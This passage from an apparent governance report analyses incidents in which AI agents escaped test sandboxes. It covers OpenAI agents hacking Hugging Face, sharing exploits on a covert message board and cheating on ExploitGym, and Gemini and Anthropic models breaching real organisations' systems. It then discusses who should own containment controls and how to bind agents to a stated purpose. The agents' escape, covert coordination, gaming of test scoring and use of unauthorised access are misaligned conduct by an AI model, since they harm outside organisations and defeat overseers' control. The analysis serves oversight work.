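The missed incident suggests that someone must be accountable for whether the list of sessions to review is complete, which is a separate job from reviewing them. However carefully Anthropic's reviewers read 141,006 sessions, they could not find an incident in a session that was missing from their list. Raftari concludes that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records were complete and that its search would have caught a problem.

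Much less is known about the Google case. In May, Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested Google's Gemini model in an environment that was supposed to be closed, and Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, confirmed this to reporters in September and said Gemini had treated the organisations' websites as part of the test. Google also said that the model stopped in all three cases and that the organisations had been told. Google reportedly did not disclose the incidents publicly at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

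Raftari had no technical report from Google, so he treats his reading of the cause as provisional. The press statements don't make clear whether Google or Irregular was supposed to confirm that the environment was closed. Gemini stopped by itself, but only after getting in, so that is not much comfort. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped once it recognised a real target, while other Anthropic models carried on.

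These two cases may be a stronger argument for naming an owner than OpenAI's case, even though the evidence about them is thinner. A person responsible for the isolation could have tried to open a public website from inside the sandbox before the test and again while it ran, which doesn't require predicting a new software flaw. This check takes little effort, but two companies that share a sandbox can easily both skip it.

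Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate its fourth incident independently, which may eventually show who was responsible for what. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

### Raftari's diagnosis of fragmented ownership

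Raftari, of Walsh College in Michigan, names "fragmented ownership" as one of six mechanisms behind the incidents. He argues that the people responsible for model evaluation, research infrastructure, corporate security, outside platforms and external assessment each had different information and made local decisions without a shared understanding of the incident. He recommends a named incident commander, a common record of the evidence, notification duties agreed in advance and the authority to pause related tests across teams.

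He reached this diagnosis by building a timeline for each company and coding every event by features such as the warning signal, the action taken and the response. He then asked whether incidents with different technical origins had exposed similar governance failures. If they had, the shared weakness would be a better target for reform than any one technical detail. He ranked statements from the companies involved, regulators and standards bodies highest as evidence, followed by attributed press reports and then unverified summaries.

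The grades indicate where a claim came from, not whether its source was impartial. For example, OpenAI's account of its own conduct gets the top grade. Raftari acknowledges that much of his evidence comes from organisations involved in the incidents, and he does not claim that his analysis is forensically independent or that it fully explains the causes.

More seriously, he studied only tests that went wrong. Most large AI companies probably divide evaluation, infrastructure and security among separate teams, so finding divided teams at three companies that had incidents isn't surprising. To show that the division matters, he would need to check whether similar tests that stayed contained more often had a single owner.

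He also states the finding in three sentences, without showing which of the five groups held which information in each case. Including outside platforms and assessors fits the Anthropic and Google cases. For OpenAI, the public evidence mostly concerns information that wasn't shared inside the company, above all between the people who responded on 27 June and the leaders who handled the repairs in July. The diagnosis is a reasonable reading of those ten days, but it is closer to a hypothesis when applied to all three companies.

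Raftari proposes a way to test this in exercises. He predicts that companies will contain incidents faster if they set stop thresholds beforehand and put one central command in charge than if they leave escalation to people's discretion. The experiment would be worth running, but it changes two things at once. The thresholds alone might explain any improvement, since an on-call engineer with a clear rule to follow may not need a commander. Running the exercise with each change alone, as well as with both, would show how much each contributes.

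### Would an owner have prevented the break-in?

For an owner of OpenAI's sandbox, the last good chance to prevent the intrusion would have come on 7 July, when evaluations resumed four days before it began. If she had asked for proof that the repair worked, she could easily have got it, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service had failed on 6 July. Two days later the agents escaped again, through what OpenAI says was a separate flaw unknown at the time. An owner who repeated the old test would probably have approved the restart in good faith.

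She would have needed to take a more drastic step, such as ordering a wide search for new flaws or removing the package service from the sandbox. Removing the service was possible, since OpenAI did so after 20 July, but it would have disrupted research that depended on it. Whether she would have accepted that disruption on 7 July depends on whether she knew that the agents were sharing what they learned.

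Agents exploited a publicly known flaw as well as new ones, and used it to take over one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July. The takeover played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but patching known flaws is routine maintenance, and a sandbox's owner should be responsible for it.

The May sighting, 46 days before the intrusion, makes a stronger case for an owner. OpenAI says the agents that re-created the message board in July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. Closing both in May would have removed a way out and one of the places where the model could pick up the habit of using it. OpenAI presents training as a separate cause, but part of that cause may have resulted from the failure to act in May.

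The model might have learned the habit anyway. OpenAI found agents in other parts of training improvising ways to communicate, and it believes this grew out of teaching them to collaborate through an approved tool. Training had also rewarded agents for some successes they achieved by probing systems they were not meant to touch. Someone responsible only for the sandbox would have had no say over those rewards.

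The design of the test also pushed the agents towards cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article from October, describes how Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors analysed the scoring. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this probably contributed to the agents' behaviour.

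OpenAI had also switched off safeguards. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI doesn't say who accepted the risk of testing without the safeguards. This may be where a named owner would have made the most difference, by asking whether the sandbox was strong enough to be the main barrier.

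OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after learning what to look for, so it may be optimistic. An earlier alert reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, but the run continued. Better detection would have helped only if somebody had decided to stop the agents.

Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Better ownership of those controls will not be enough on its own either. An owner with full information could plausibly have interrupted the chain of events in May or June, and would have had a smaller chance in July, but nobody can reliably estimate either chance.

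Most companies face an easier problem than OpenAI did because they don't run thousands of agents with hacking skills and reduced safeguards. Raftari cautions against applying his conclusions directly to ordinary chatbots. The retailer's refund agent is more likely to fail as the Anthropic and Google tests did, through a connection that everyone assumed someone else had checked.

At OpenAI, the owner would have needed unusually wide authority. She would have had to receive reports from research staff and security responders, delay a test that researchers wanted, take a shared service away from other projects and challenge how the company trained its models. A sandbox engineer named as owner could have noticed all of these problems but lacked the power to fix most of them.

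## Choosing the executive who answers for containment

A company that wants its containment owner to be able to delay a launch or take a service away from another project has to choose an executive, because few other employees can do either. The executive answers for whether each control has a capable owner, settles disputes between those owners, and pays for repairs their budgets can't cover. She doesn't have to run the controls herself, and each control's owner still answers for whether it works.

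Five tests help to compare the candidates. The executive should be able to change the systems involved, or order someone to. She needs money to fix them. She should not lose a bonus or miss a launch date if she stops the agent. Staff must be able to reach her, or a deputy with the same powers, at any hour. And she has to know what the agent is for, or she won't recognise when it is doing the wrong thing.

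The ratings below are judgements about a typical large company, and an unusual reporting line could change any of them.

| Candidate | Technical control | Budget | Independence from delivery | Emergency availability | Knowledge of business purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISO | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Chief information or technology officer | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Partial |
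| Head of compliance or legal | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Ethics office | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Chief AI officer | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Business head who deploys the agent | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong |

### The candidates

The CISO starts with the best emergency arrangements. Security teams in large companies already work in shifts, revoke credentials and rehearse their response to intrusions, and a runaway agent calls for much the same work. Many CISOs also have some influence over how engineers build things. Of the 650 who answered the survey behind Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 85% said that secure software development was part of their job. (Splunk, a Cisco company, sells security and monitoring software.)

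Other executives control most of the systems and the money, which makes the job harder for a CISO. In the same survey, 73% said their leadership had unrealistic expectations about how fast they could fix vulnerabilities, and 42% called budget a moderate or significant obstacle. Nakash adds that a CISO can't answer for a model that gives customers wrong answers, or for a hiring tool that discriminates. He is right about AI risk as a whole, but containment is a narrower job. It covers security questions, such as whether a script can leave the sandbox or a credential can pay out more than $200, but not whether $200 is the right limit. A CISO could therefore answer for containment if customer service and finance set the payout limits and engineering had to carry out the repairs she ordered.

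A chief information officer (CIO) usually runs a company's internal systems, and a chief technology officer (CTO) runs the technology it sells. Either can tell engineers to drop their other work and rebuild the payment check tonight, which a CISO often can't. But that executive also promised to deliver the agent by a certain date, so stopping it delays her own project. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic AI and the Looming Board-Level Security Crisis* (2025), a post by a security vendor, blames many failures on companies that treat agents as a CIO's project and involve security, legal and business staff late or never. A company can reduce the conflict by letting someone outside her department test the controls and stop the agent without her consent, while she still runs the repairs.

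Compliance and legal officers gain little from a launch. They are used to telling executives "no" and keeping records that will stand up in a dispute. But they rarely have engineers, credentials or a night shift, and they may struggle to borrow them. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 662 technology leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and only 11% identified legal, compliance and risk teams as critical to achieving their objectives. A company could give its compliance chief her own engineers, but she would then be running the controls she is supposed to check, and the company would have to find someone else to check them.

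An ethics office is the most likely to ask whether an agent should have the power to refuse refunds, or to notice that the agent turns away customers who write poor English. Those customers' losses may never appear in the retailer's accounts. But ethics bodies usually only advise. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a project to put them on drones a few weeks after its AI ethics board had voted against a pilot. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board's influence came from the publicity around the resignations, which an internal office can't easily repeat. A company that takes ethics seriously could give the office a veto over new uses of agents without making it responsible for a sandbox.

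A chief AI officer may be the only executive who knows how many agents the company has. Palo Alto Networks would make this officer accountable for a register of agents that lists their data, privileges, owners and controls. That is a smaller job than answering for containment, and it probably suits the post better, because companies and governments often create the post to spread the use of AI. In April 2025 the White House described the chief AI officers of US federal agencies as "change agents and AI advocates". An advocate can be careful, but she has the same conflict of interest as the CTO and often lacks the CTO's engineers. The objection is weaker if she runs the platform that all the company's agents depend on, because she can then limit or stop them herself.

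The business head knows what the agent is for. At the retailer, the head of customer service would see that 300 refunds for the same kettle in one night made no sense, whereas the CISO might see 300 valid payments. Nakash argues that the person who deployed an agent is responsible for its actions, and this seems fair when customer service gets the savings. But the head of customer service can't repair anything herself, and she has reasons to set generous limits and keep the agent running. Charging mistaken refunds to her budget would give her a reason to want tighter limits.

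For most companies with their own engineers, the CIO or CTO looks like the best choice. That executive lacks independence, but a second person can make up for this by testing the controls and holding a separate power to stop the agent. It is harder to give a CISO or compliance chief control over engineers who report to somebody else. A CISO or compliance chief looks like the better choice where security already runs the company's credentials, networks and sandboxes, or where the CTO has a record of overriding warnings.

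### Organisational models

Nakash proposes one accountable executive, with named owners beneath her for eight classes of AI risk. Whoever already owns a type of risk also owns it when AI is involved, so the general counsel remains responsible for regulation and the privacy chief for personal data. The accountable executive could be the CISO, the CIO or someone appointed for the role, and she must be able to shut down any AI system alone, even at 2 a.m.

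The $200 refund limit shows a weakness in this scheme. Nakash makes the CISO responsible for permissions, the chief financial officer for money that systems can spend, and the business head for the reliability of a model's output. The limit involves all three, so each owner could leave it to the others. The executive above them can decide who owns it, but only if somebody brings it to her. A company that adopts his scheme would do better to assign an owner to each control than to each class of risk.

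Dux Raymond Sy of AvePoint, a software company, focuses on the people below the executive. In SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026), he asks companies to name someone for each of four roles per agent: an owner accountable for its purpose and limits, a reviewer who samples its work, an approver who signs off high-stakes actions, and an escalation lead who can shut it down. A company could do this quickly. But Sy describes the owner as the person the company calls at 2 a.m., and he gives the escalation lead the power to stop the agent. Unless one person holds both roles, the owner has to call someone else to stop it. Sy cites AvePoint research in which 88% of organisations had an agent-related breach within a year, but he doesn't compare companies that had named these people with companies that had not.

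Palo Alto Networks would give all decision rights to an "Agentic Governance Council" drawn from several departments. The council would meet monthly and report to the board each quarter. Its members would hear from security, finance and customer service before deciding anything, which helps when a decision affects all of them. But a request to connect the delivery service would wait about two weeks on average for the next meeting, and engineers might connect it first and ask afterwards. In an emergency, that wait would be too long, since the refund agent pays out about $43 million in 30 days. The council would presumably let someone act sooner, but Palo Alto Networks does not say who.

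Nakash complains that nobody can fire a committee. But a chief executive can fire its chair, so the company could give the chair the final decision and sole accountability, and have the other members advise her. Palo Alto Networks relies on conversations with more than 3,000 European business leaders, from which it concludes that three in four current agent projects are heading for significant security problems. It offers no results from companies that have set up councils.

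Deloitte prefers to split ownership. Each significant use of AI would have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, along with a map of who may approve, pause or restrict the system. The CISO would help define the security controls and escalation rules but would not own the business outcome by default. This puts decisions with the people who know most about them. Deloitte also recommends one accountable owner for the outcome but doesn't specify which of the three it should be. It is therefore unclear what happens when security, legal and the business disagree, which CPO Magazine says boards should ask. Deloitte's survey and interviews cover how technology leaders see their roles, so they can't show whether companies that split ownership have fewer failures.

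AI developers have more reason to employ a specialist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, this officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and oversees its implementation, including whether it gets enough resources. The officer and the chief executive propose policy changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff who suspect a breach can go to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. At least one board member receives any complaint about the officer.

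Few companies give anyone this much authority over AI, and the routes that bypass the officer are a sensible precaution. The officer may still have divided loyalties. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an October 2024 announcement, reports that the post passed from one co-founder, chief technology officer Sam McCandlish, to another, chief science officer Jared Kaplan. Executives of that rank understand the models and can get things done, but their main job is to build those models.

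This arrangement has a mixed record. Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged small lapses in the policy's first year, such as staff finishing a set of tests three days late, so the arrangement does produce some candid self-criticism. But it did not prevent Anthropic's models from breaking into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. That isn't necessarily the officer's failure, because the policy does not list isolating test environments among the officer's duties. A company can therefore have a powerful safety officer and still have nobody checking whether a sandbox is connected to the internet.

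### Personal accountability in banking

Finance has the longest experience with making named individuals accountable. In 2013 a UK parliamentary commission reported that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, another case of the problem of many hands. The commission proposed what became the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016.

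Regulators must approve each senior manager before she takes up the post. The bank gives them a statement of her responsibilities and a map of responsibilities across the firm, which makes gaps easier to find. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can penalise her personally, but only if they show that she failed to take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken. An early version of the law would have made her prove that she had taken those steps, but the government dropped this requirement before the regime began.

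One case under the regime closely resembles a containment problem. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, run by another company in the same group, and many customers lost proper access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators, fined TSB's former CIO, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready. The sandbox owner at an AI developer could similarly be asked whether they took reasonable steps to check an outside evaluator's promise that a test environment was offline.

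It is less clear how much the regime has improved banking. When the PRA evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms that responded said it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to give their supervisor a favourable answer, and better behaviour does not necessarily lead to fewer failures. The regulators have penalised only a handful of senior managers under the regime. The threat of penalties may be deterring misconduct, or managers may not take it seriously because penalties are so rare.

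Stronger evidence that personal consequences change decisions comes from the 19th century. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when a banker's creditors could pursue his personal wealth. State laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors only if the couple had married after the laws passed, so bankers who had married later had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more heavily and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Since the date of a wedding has little to do with a banker's skill, the difference in liability probably caused much of the difference in risk.

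A retailer can't put its CTO's family fortune at risk, and a performance appraisal is a much weaker incentive. But the retailer can still copy the banking rule's map of responsibilities and its test of reasonable steps. That rule is less harsh than the personal consequence Nakash asks for, and probably better, because an executive who expects to be punished for bad luck has a reason to refuse the job or hide incidents.

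### When the named person lacks control

Without such a test, a company can punish someone for a failure she could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly hold a human responsible for an automated system's behaviour when that person had limited control over it. The human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

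One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control room indicator showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and made the situation worse, and they took much of the early blame. A dashboard could mislead an executive in the same way if it reported that the refund agent's credential was revoked while the payment system still accepted it.

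Elish's subjects were operators and pilots, who had little say in the design of their equipment. An executive has more bargaining power and can refuse the role until she gets a budget. At the retailer, the night engineer is most like Elish's operators. Managers could blame her for taking 20 minutes to stop the agent and never ask why they had let it pay refunds without a limit on the total. Naming an executive gives the engineer some protection, provided the executive actually controls the system.

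CISOs often lack control over the systems they answer for. According to the Infosecurity Magazine article on Fastly's survey, 94% of organisations are changing their policies on CISO liability. Some are involving the board more or defining the role more clearly, which could give the CISO more control. Others are adding legal protection, which may be fair to the CISO but doesn't make systems more secure.

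Splunk found that 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine uses this figure to argue that CISOs are exposed when AI agents misbehave, although the figure is about security incidents in general. The article also cites a California rule, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The rule does not by itself move liability from the company to its CISO.

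The two best-known American cases are also narrower than the survey might suggest, and neither involved an AI agent. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of crimes connected with covering up a breach, not of failing to prevent one. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief over what the company had told investors. The agency dropped the case in November 2025, a few months after Splunk's survey, so some of the anxiety may have eased.

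### Why surveys disagree about the CISO

Splunk reports that 96% of CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management, but only 13% of respondents in ISACA's poll named the CISO as the person ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. Both figures can be accurate, because a CISO can have AI governance duties at a company where the chief executive answers for the result. *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era*, by Splunk's own CISO, Fanning, describes those duties as shaping policy, vetting models and ensuring secure adoption. Splunk also describes CISOs sharing accountability with CIOs and CTOs, and if it had surveyed CIOs instead, nearly all of them might have claimed responsibility for AI governance too.

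Splunk also surveyed only CISOs, who were describing their own jobs, and people tend to notice their own contribution more than other people's. ISACA surveyed people in several functions. The type of incident matters too. Fastly asked about breaches, which are plainly security matters, and 73% of respondents named the CISO.

Some companies have no CISO. In Deloitte's survey, 49% of organisations reported having the role in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. If that share also applied to ISACA's respondents, the 13% who named the CISO would be at most 27% of those whose organisation had one, so missing CISOs would explain only a small part of the gap. Deloitte's 49% may itself be too low, because Fastly's respondents would be unlikely to name a CISO so often if half of large organisations had none.

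Splunk did not publish the wording of its question, so its 96% figure is hard to use. The figure suggests that a company's CISO is already doing some of the work, but a company choosing an owner still has to find out whether the CISO can stop an agent or pay for a repair.

### Two models at the retailer

Shortly before Christmas, the retailer's customer service department asks to raise the refund limit from $200 to $400, because more orders will cost over $200. At 20 refunds a minute, the agent could then pay out up to $8,000 a minute instead of $4,000.

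If the CTO is the single accountable executive, she asks finance about the possible loss and security about the credential, then decides whether to approve the change. This could take a day. She pays for the change and answers for it if it goes wrong, but few of the consequences of approving or refusing it affect her directly. She may refuse too readily because customers who wait for large refunds complain to somebody else, or agree too readily if her bonus depends on how much work the agent handles.

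Under split ownership, the CISO has already set a standard that requires a person to approve the larger refunds of any agent that could otherwise spend more than $5,000 a minute. The head of customer service can raise the limit to $250 without asking the CISO, because 20 refunds a minute at $250 come to $5,000. If she wants $400, she has to hire people to approve the larger refunds. This is a better way to choose the limit because she pays for the approvers and bears the losses, so she has a reason to consider whether raising it is worth it.

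Split ownership works less well when an engineer makes a mistake. While changing the limit, he applies it to each request instead of each order, and the agent starts paying two full refunds on the same order. The CISO's standard was sound and customer service chose a reasonable figure, so both can say their part worked. Deloitte's technical owner would answer for the faulty code, but still nobody would answer for the control as a whole. If the CTO were the single executive in charge of containment, he would have to answer for the whole control and order the repair.

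The retailer can combine the better features of both arrangements. The CTO answers for containment overall, the CISO sets the standard and can stop the agent without the CTO's approval, and the head of customer service chooses amounts within the standard and bears the losses. This requires three people to cooperate, but only the CTO has to explain a failure to the chief executive.

### How company size changes the choice

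A shop with 15 employees has none of these executives. Its owner-manager has the authority, the budget and the knowledge of the business, and she will probably be the one called when something goes wrong at night, but she lacks technical skill and independence. An outside technician can check the settings, and she can keep the agent's refund money in a separate account with a small balance, so that she knows the most it could refund even if the other controls failed completely.

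At a retailer with 300 employees, the CTO is usually the natural choice. The security manager often reports to her and may hesitate to overrule her, so the finance director is a better independent check. He can ask for the result of the last test, or have the payments provider block the agent's account, without understanding the sandbox.

A large group might run 50 agents with three controls each, or 150 controls. If the accountable executive spent two hours a quarter on each control, she would spend 300 hours a quarter, more than half her working time. She needs named owners beneath her, and the split between business and security becomes hard to avoid because no single executive knows what all 50 agents are for. Where different executives run internal systems and customer products, the group also has to decide whether the CIO, the CTO or someone above both, such as the chief operating officer,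 answers for containment.

In a large group of agents, some will also lose their owners over time. Nakash warns that the most common unowned system is one whose builder has left the company. If one in eight owners changed jobs each year, about six of the 50 agents would lose their owners. The executive could own any such agent herself until she names a new owner, which would give her a good reason to name one quickly.

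## Assigning purpose binding: who sets the limits and who enforces them

An agent whose owner has left usually keeps its permissions, even if nobody still at the company knows why it needed them. Purpose binding ties those permissions to a documented job. Several departments have to contribute, so the company must decide who does each part and who is accountable for the result.

The head of a department is usually the best accountable owner for an agent that mainly serves that department. At the retailer, that is the head of customer service, provided the CISO's standard limits her choices and the CTO guarantees her some engineering time. NHIMG, a trade publisher that covers machine identities, similarly recommends one accountable product or platform owner for each agent, supported by identity and security teams.

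### The work in order

The business owner writes the purpose before anyone creates an account for the agent. A purpose such as "help customers" would permit almost anything. The SC Media commentary recommends stating the task, the permitted methods, the outcomes the agent must avoid and the systems it must not touch.

Engineers and the identity team, who issue accounts and credentials, then turn the purpose into permissions, allowed destinations and spending limits. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own account, with roles that cover only the data and resources its task needs. If the refund agent shared an account with a reporting tool, the payment system couldn't tell them apart, and engineers couldn't restrict one without restricting the other.

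Compliance or privacy staff check the purpose and the permissions against law and company policy before the agent starts work, but they don't have to design the permissions. In the fictional bank that Cuneo and colleagues use as an example, compliance keeps the record of which laws apply, and the owners of payments, security and other services translate those laws into technical requirements.

Someone other than the requester should approve exceptions. At the retailer, the CISO can approve exceptions to her own standard, but finance should also agree if an exception raises the possible loss. Each exception needs an end date. Microsoft recommends "just-in-time" access, which gives an agent an extra privilege only when a task requires it.

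Permissions also need regular review, because the job and the systems around it change. The identity team lists what the agent can do and what it has actually done, the business owner decides which permissions the job still needs, and security checks a sample of those decisions. Cuneo and colleagues also propose reassessing an agent whenever its data, model, tools, scale or authority changes.

When the job ends, the business owner retires the agent. The identity team revokes its credentials, engineers remove its connections, and security confirms that the old credentials no longer work. If the agent has no owner, the accountable executive must decide whether to retire it.

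### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Compliance staff will find much of this familiar, because data protection law has a similar rule for personal data. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule is called purpose limitation in English and *Zweckbindung*, literally "purpose binding", in the German text.

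Two neighbouring rules are similar to other parts of the control. Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what the purpose requires, much as least privilege limits an account's access. Article 5(1)(e) limits how long an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people, which resembles an expiry date.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies these principles to agents in *Data protection and privacy risks*. It warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. It also tells them not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

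Limiting the use of data is still different from limiting actions. The refund agent could use a customer's details only to process her refund, as the law requires, yet accidentally pay her ten times. It could also make only correct refunds while copying remarks about customers' illnesses into a marketing file. A spending limit would restrict the overpayment but not the copying, which purpose limitation is meant to prevent. Purpose limitation also does not cover an agent deleting a product catalogue, because the catalogue contains no personal data.

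The law also allows further uses that are compatible with the original purpose. Deciding what is compatible takes judgement, which a payment system can't provide because it only accepts or rejects requests. Article 5(2) makes the "controller" responsible for complying and for being able to demonstrate compliance. The controller is normally the company as a whole, so the company still has to choose a person inside it to handle this.

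### Four limits for the refund agent

The head of customer service writes this purpose: "Refund customers for online orders that arrived late, damaged or incomplete, or never arrived." The retailer derives four limits from it.

| What it limits | Enforced limit | Who chooses it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent can issue refunds, but cannot make other payments or create store credit | Head of customer service | Identity team, through the credential |
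| Target | Money goes only to the card or account that paid for an order with an open complaint | Head of customer service, after a compliance check | Engineering, in the payment system |
| Amount | $200 per order in total, with hourly caps of $75,000 by day and $10,000 overnight | Head of customer service, within the CISO's standard; finance agrees the hourly caps | Engineering, in the payment system |
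| Time | The credential stops working after 31 March unless the head of customer service renews it | CISO sets the longest period allowed | Identity team |

Finance chose the overnight cap after finding that genuine complaints between midnight and 8 a.m. had never justified more than $10,000 an hour in refunds. That cap would have reduced the eight-hour loss in the earlier example from $480,000 to $80,000. The daytime cap is much weaker because it has to be higher than the agent's usual $60,000 an hour. It would catch an agent that sped up but not one that paid undeserved refunds at its normal pace.

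Raftari proposes a general rule for checks like these. In slightly simplified notation, an agent may carry out an action *a* only if this equals 1:

Allow(*a*) = 1[*a* ∈ *A*] × 1[resource(*a*) ∈ *W*] × 1[risk(*a*) < τ] × 1[*q* = valid]

Each bracket counts as 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. *A* is the set of permitted actions and *W* is the list of permitted resources, such as accounts or servers. The action's risk must be below the threshold τ, and the authorisation *q* must not have expired. Because the rule multiplies the four results, failing any one condition blocks the action. A $60 refund to the card that paid for the order gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so it goes through. If the agent tries to send the $60 to a different card, the result is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

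Raftari developed the rule for security tests, and Google's case shows why the list of resources matters. In two of the three intrusions, Gemini used credentials found in public repositories, and in the third it guessed a password. Under this rule, working credentials would not have been enough, because the organisations' systems were not on the list.

He doesn't specify how to score the risk of a single action. Scoring each refund separately would have the same weakness as a ceiling per order, so the check has to include earlier payments. If *r* is the new refund, *s* is what the agent has already refunded on that order, *h* is what it has paid out this hour and *H* is the hourly cap, the payment system should require both *s* + *r* ≤ $200 and *h* + *r* ≤ *H*. The engineer who accidentally applied the limit to each request instead of each order had in effect left out *s*.

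The rule is a proposal, and its main benefit is a hypothesis. Raftari predicts that enforced limits will lead to fewer unauthorised actions outside the test than written instructions alone. That seems very likely, provided the agent cannot change the limits or bypass the system that checks them.

### Why the purpose and the permissions diverge

Even careful engineers can't enforce all of the refund agent's purpose. The payment system can check the courier's records to see whether a parcel was late, but the agent has to judge from a photograph whether a vase arrived broken. The permission is wider than the purpose from the first day, because it allows refunds for damage that never happened. The head of customer service should know about this gap so that she can decide whether to accept it or have a person approve the larger damage claims.

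Other gaps come from convenience. The order database may offer access to all orders or none, and an engineer with a deadline will choose all. An agent may also run under the account of whoever built it. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts and surveyed 370 executives. One interviewee in healthcare described how a colleague with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with someone who had no such access, who could then get at the records through the agent. (Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.)

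The head of customer service must notice when the permissions no longer match the purpose, because she knows what the job requires. But she probably can't read a payment system's settings, and the engineers who can may not know that the agent stopped handling furniture orders in June. The identity team should therefore give her a list in plain language, such as "can read every order since 2019", and she should cross out whatever the job doesn't need. It is better to generate the list from the live systems, as Elsayed and Jones suggest for their "agent cards", because a hand-typed list can go out of date, just as the stated purpose can.

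A maturity model from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also treats a written purpose as necessary for spotting unusual behaviour, because monitoring needs something to compare the behaviour with. According to the model, companies at this stage still rely on periodic reviews. An excessive permission can therefore remain usable until the next review.

Many companies seem to set boundaries for agents without enforcing them. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and 66% said they had clear guardrails defining what agents may do. When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% automatically block the action, while 38% require human approval and 24% only log it. In Elsayed and Jones' survey, 80% of executives rated automatic blocking as critical or highly critical. The two surveys asked different people, but the contrast suggests that more companies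 want automatic blocking than have it.

### Creeping permissions and orphaned agents

Permissions tend to grow because people have a reason to add them but rarely a reason to remove them. An engineer who gives the refund agent access to supplier accounts to fix an urgent problem gets thanked. If the engineer removes that access a week later, people notice only if the removal breaks something.

According to Kiteworks, 40% of the developers in 1Password's survey said they grant agents access that continues after the task is finished. In roughly four in ten organisations, agents reached data that nobody had approved for them. Kiteworks also reports that agents accessed about twice as much data as people had approved, but it doesn't explain how respondents measured this, so the figure is probably more an impression than a count.

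An orphaned agent is one that keeps running after its owner has left or moved to another job. Surveys don't measure these agents directly, but they cover whether companies retire agents properly. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, adds that 68% reviewed permissions periodically, 52% had a defined process for creating or onboarding agents, and 19% were highly confident that agents were fully retired when no longer needed. Simko's employer, Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

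The survey's most prominent figure is that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite it as the share that found agents "nobody had approved", but the survey doesn't support that wording. Simko describes agents created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. A department head could well have approved some of them, and those agents may have had owners the security team didn't know about.

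Figures on how companies create agents also vary. Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations in another survey, commissioned by the security vendor Oasis, lack policies for creating AI identities. That is hard to reconcile with the 52% who reported a creation or onboarding process. Perhaps many companies have an informal process but no written policy. The general finding that few companies have a process for retiring agents is more believable than any exact percentage, because companies generally put more effort into launching things than into shutting them down.

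### An expiry date for every agent

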